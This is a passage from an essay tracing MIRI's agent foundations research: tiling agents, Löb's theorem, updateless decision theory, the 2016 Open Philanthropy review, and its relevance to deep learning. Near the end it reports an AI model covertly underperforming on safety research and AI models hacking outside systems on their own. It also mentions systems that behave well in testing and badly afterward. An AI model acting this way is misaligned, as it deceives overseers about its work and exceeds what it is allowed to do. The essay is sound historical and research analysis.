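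Soares's work on the original tiling problem shows the drawback of this. He reported that he had stumbled on a solution and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." When Demski and colleagues went over the problem's history in 2025, they cited no such paper and still described the logical approach as facing serious obstacles. Without a public proof, outsiders cannot give the claim much weight.

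In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they thought AI was advancing faster than they were. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project.

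This verdict applied to the attempt to replace gradient descent, not to agent foundations, where the same update highlights two new results. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, whereas older models take the boundary as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses, as is normal for an agent smaller than its world.

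### The turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon gives two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. The public and politicians were also more willing to listen than MIRI had thought. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doomsday. A dissenting note in the update argues that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI should do more experimental work to support regulation.

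The agent foundations team lasted a little longer, leaving at the end of June 2024. MIRI said this was because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. MIRI still praised the team's work and did not say that the mathematics had been a mistake.

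### Does probability remove the obstacle?

Demski kept studying how an agent can trust its successors, now without requiring proofs. Earlier writers seem to disagree about whether dropping that requirement helps. Armstrong thought that probabilistic agents escape Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares had found that the procrastination paradox recurs in Christiano's probabilistic system.

Both can be right, because they are about different failures. The proof of Löb's theorem derives certainties from other certainties. With probabilities below 1, an agent loses some confidence at each step. For example, someone who is 95% sure of a claim, and 95% sure that it implies φ, may be only 90% sure of φ. So the theorem need not stop a probabilistic agent from trusting its successor. But escaping Löb's theorem does not prevent the procrastination paradox, which affects agents that trust too easily.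 As Demski and colleagues point out, Armstrong also did not show that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves.

Logical induction partly answers the question of how an agent can trust its successor. Logical inductors expect their future probabilities to be better than their present ones, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes as strong trust in their own reasoning. However, a logical inductor only assigns probabilities, and trust in its later beliefs does not amount to trust in a successor's actions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index lists two 2018 posts that try to get from one to the other, including "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

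*Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, takes a different approach, examining when an agent that maximises expected utility would have a reason to rewrite itself. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. They choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but before the toss, committing to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that would refuse on heads therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, while an updateless agent would pay without rewriting itself.

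In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single step. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that outcomes depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. The proof is short, because the agent could have directly chosen any behaviour that a modification would produce. But an agent that has already settled all its later choices isn't really trusting anyone, so the result doesn't address the kind of trust that the Vingean principle is about.

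Their main theorem concerns a version that makes one choice at a time. Such an agent can get stuck. Imagine that it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and it would gain by becoming the kind of agent that plans both presses together. The theorem needs five assumptions, one of which rules out such traps:

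- A modification changes the agent's response to just one observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response by modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify oneself and then giving that response anyway.
- The agent knows that its later choice will come from its present decision rule, but not what the choice will be.
- It expects whatever the rule picks to be at least as good as the best option available.
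- Choosing the later response separately gives the same result as choosing both responses together.

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a response can't do better than the best pair of responses, and the agent already expects its own rule to do as well as that pair.

The results depend most on the fourth assumption. Demski and colleagues admit that it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. Löb's theorem no longer blocks the agent's trust, but much of that trust is now assumed. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Logical induction can help with those, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory, because the theory relies on the agent's earliest judgements and a logical inductor's earliest judgements can be almost anything. The paper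 presents its results as sketches that are still a long way from practical advice.

### Changes that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, returns to proofs. Amin proposes letting a system change itself in any way, so long as each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. This is close to what the graduate student had once suggested to MIRI. Amin thinks it has become practical because proof checkers have improved and language models can now write both the changes and the proofs, which the checker verifies so that nobody has to trust the model.

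Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level can alter the rules of the one below. One proposed change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24. The proof checker Lean verifies a proof that existing programs behave as before, so "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. A change that doubles every numerical result fails because no such proof exists.

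This avoids the Löbian obstacle without solving it. The system doesn't have to prove that whatever the checker accepts is true, because people outside the system have already decided to trust the checker. The obstacle would return if the system had to prove for itself that a replacement checker of equal strength was sound. Amin lets the system change its rules for accepting modifications, but only with approval from the level above. The paper doesn't discuss Löb's theorem, and it leaves open the proof theory of repeated reflection.

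MIRI had in mind successors that might redesign even a small checker, though an engineer might reasonably answer that such a checker never needs replacing. Amin's proofs are also limited to showing that old programs still give the same results, which is much easier to state than safety.

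## Was the work relevant to deep learning?

Apart from any gaps in the mathematics, critics doubted that the agenda would apply to the AI people were likely to build, which increasingly meant deep learning. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied the question at length in 2016 before deciding how much money to give MIRI.

### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what another hire might contribute. All five belonged to highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for HOL.

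Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisors reviewing each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

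Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought that few computer scientists could do such work. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors thought the student would get a good deal more done with one.

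The advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance tentative and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

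One reviewer gave double Q-learning as an example of the research they would rather see. Q-learning, a popular way of training a system by trial and error, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Double Q-learning corrects this and also improved the performance of deep learning systems. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that such work was worth doing, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

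MIRI had predicted a lukewarm reception. Before the reviews began, Soares gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would rate one of the logical uncertainty papers "meh", with 20% each for "good" and "bad". He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of "good". He said serious technical flaws would surprise him. However, one reviewer found enough problems in a proof to say that nobody could rely on its results as written. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

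MIRI also warned that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, the poor reviews are only weak evidence against the work, but outsiders also had hardly any way to find out whether the work was good.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, part of it as compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, hoped that MIRI's new machine-learning agenda would go better, and credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001.

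The following year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

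### Dewey's case for and against

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, explained the doubts in more detail. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of its reasons, so he wrote down the version he found most compelling:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems, people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
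2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So designers who lack such an account are likely to cause a catastrophe.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with AIXI and with standard decision theory, and he thought that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also saw HRAD as a form of basic science, which has an excellent record in other fields. But he doubted that this work would ever apply to real machines.

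Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He thought engineers would have to approximate HRAD's ideals, and a workable approximation might lose the properties that made the ideals attractive. HRAD's concepts might also be a poor fit for real systems. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs may technically be a rough version of Solomonoff's ideal learner, but knowing this may not help anyone understand how the network works or might fail. Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%.

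He also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of it, although some had taken up other MIRI topics such as corrigibility. He knew this kind of evidence could mislead, because few professional philosophers had embraced MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy. For the decision theory, however, he could rely on a few philosophers who had studied it seriously, while his technical advisors, the AI researchers who had studied HRAD most closely for him, were mostly unconvinced.

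Given both doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research. He then lowered this to 10%, because he expected other research to make HRAD largely unnecessary. He still wanted someone to keep working on it, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

Dewey favoured an alternative called "learning to reason from humans". Most AI training rewards good results and lets the system's way of reasoning emerge as a by-product. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning itself, on human examples or on people's approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting.

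Dewey drew here on Christiano's argument that a system doesn't need to understand people perfectly. Even a vague idea of what people want is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. Christiano thought a system that starts out roughly right will ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, so people can correct its remaining mistakes.

Dewey also expected some warning if he was wrong. If ignorance about ideal reasoning causes many hidden problems, some of them should show up in weaker systems, and researchers could then turn to HRAD. He admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

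One reader suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually affect MIRI's approach too. Logical inductors, for instance, have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

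In a comment on Dewey's essay, Soares called the four-step argument a decent summary but changed the third step. He expected an advanced AI to have bugs, but he was worried about early choices that look small and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared these to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this was still a major source of security holes. Soares also thought most failures would be undramatic. Either the project would fail to produce a general AI, or its staff would see that the system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in time.

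Soares didn't think anyone had to implement a theory of logical uncertainty directly. Machine learning researchers use probability theory to justify their methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This is a fair answer to Dewey's point about axioms, but unlike probability theory, logical uncertainty had not proved useful in machine learning.

### Where the two sides disagreed

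Soares had told the reviewers that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He also did not think they disagreed with him about how likely people were, by default, to understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems. He guessed that they disagreed instead about how hard it would be to align AI without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

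An online post, written after a conversation with Soares, explains why MIRI was so pessimistic about the first. The designers of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, understand how it searches through moves and how its neural networks were trained, but they don't understand as well what a trained network is doing when it suggests a move. MIRI feared that in advanced AI, the most powerful planning would happen inside networks like these, in pursuit of goals that nobody had chosen. HRAD was an attempt to learn enough about good planning to keep it in the part of the system that designers understand. According to the post, MIRI's reasons for approaching this through topics such as decision theory were mostly intuitions that were hard to argue for.

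Soares said he would be less worried if building a highly capable AI required understanding good reasoning, but he expected that it didn't. So the success of deep learning doesn't by itself refute MIRI's case, since MIRI feared that people would build capable AI without that understanding.

The case assumes that there is something fairly simple to understand. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was then sceptical of the agenda, called this assumption "realism about rationality". He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation. Fitness is essential to biology, but it has no simple formula because it depends on almost everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, a short mathematical theory will miss most of what matters.

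Ngo has since changed his mind and now works on agent foundations. In the discussion of his *What just happened?* (2026), a reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that physics must have looked just as hopeless before Newton, and life before Darwin. He said that people working on a subject can't easily tell whether it is messy or just not understood yet, but accepted that some subjects have stayed messy.

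Not everyone at MIRI recognised themselves in Ngo's description. Demski, for one, doubted that there was a "true rationality" or a true decision theory to discover, and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about how agents think. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, show how much such differences had muddled the debate. They separate four arguments for HRAD:

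- HRAD produces some useful knowledge, whether or not other research would produce more. Critics answer that it might also speed up AI.
- People have little hope of aligning AI while they are so confused about what agents are, and HRAD can make them less confused. Critics answer that other research does this too, and that rough ideas are of little use when several steps separate them from real systems.
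- HRAD will lead to a theory precise enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up. Critics answer that no such theory exists, or that it would be too hard to apply.
- HRAD will lead to a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. Critics give the same answers as before.

Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the last argument, although some critics seemed to be attacking it. Several people there, including Soares, Yudkowsky and Demski, had made the second, the "deconfusion" argument. Yudkowsky had made a similar point before the 2016 review. He expected the complicated parts of MIRI's results not to apply to real AI systems. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open, and later from the simple ideas central to the solutions.

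This aim is more modest and more plausible than developing a complete theory of ideal reasoning. It is also harder to test, because the work can succeed without producing a usable algorithm, as long as it helps people who work on real AI systems think more clearly.

### After deep learning succeeded

Deep learning produced today's most capable AI systems in about half of the advisors' 20 years. This bears most directly on the second of Soares's two disagreements with the reviewers. Basic research didn't change what kind of AI came first, and MIRI's own attempt to find a replacement for gradient descent largely failed. Ngo agrees that the people who expected existing methods to get close to general AI have turned out to be right. He adds that the field got there without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which is close to what Soares had feared.

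Even people who like the mathematics disagree about its relevance. An early contributor, who came up with the main result behind a paper on cooperation between programs, wrote in reply to Ngo that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI that companies are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo considers the work on cooperation and decision theory very deep, but concedes that nobody has yet built on it in ways that make this obvious. This is well short of the axiomatic theory Dewey had been looking for, one that helped someone design or fix a real system.

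The agenda's concepts have a clearer link to research on neural networks. Garrabrant and four others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which is about when training will produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and when that goal will differ from the one its designers intended. This is close to the problem that he and Demski had called subsystem alignment. Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of contribution, a clearly stated problem that people can understand without knowing Löb's theorem or logical induction. But the overlap doesn't show how much of the idea came from the 2014 agenda.

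The work on trusting successors has been less relevant so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), named partly after Schmidhuber's design, rewrites its own code and runs tests to see whether the new version is better. It doesn't use proofs, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. It shows that a system can usefully improve itself without proofs, but not that tests would be enough for a system that could behave well during testing and badly afterward.

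Dewey's preferred alternative has had mixed results too. Today's leading models learn from human writing and from people's judgements of their answers. This is close to what Dewey had in mind, although he wanted to train the reasoning itself. One of Ngo's readers thought that safety research had become surprisingly good and that Christiano and Amodei had predicted events better than anyone else. Ngo found the claim about safety research bizarre, given recent incidents in which AI models had hacked into outside systems on their own.

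Researchers at the AI companies also report serious gaps. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that fully explaining what happens inside a model has proved difficult. This supports MIRI's view that people would build capable systems without understanding them, but it doesn't show that HRAD would have provided that understanding. Lindsey's team is having more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text, which nobody could have developed without networks to study.

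OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This supports Soares and Fallenstein's warning against leaving alignment research to AI. It is a reason for people to do more of the research themselves, but not to choose decision theory over studying the models.

Ngo thinks the funding decisions of 2016 and 2017 did lasting damage. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and almost $10 million to university groups, so less than a tenth of its AI safety money went to MIRI. Ngo accuses Dewey of deferring to researchers who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously. This is only partly fair. Dewey did care about winning over mainstream researchers, but he gave the most weight to the opinions of his technical advisors, who he thought understood why alignment mattered.

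Ngo makes a stronger point in the second part of *What just happened?*, where he argues that the research funders preferred, "pragmatic" alignment work on existing AI systems, helped the three leading companies make AI more capable. If so, one advantage of HRAD's distance from deep learning was that the research was less likely to speed up the technology it was meant to make safe.
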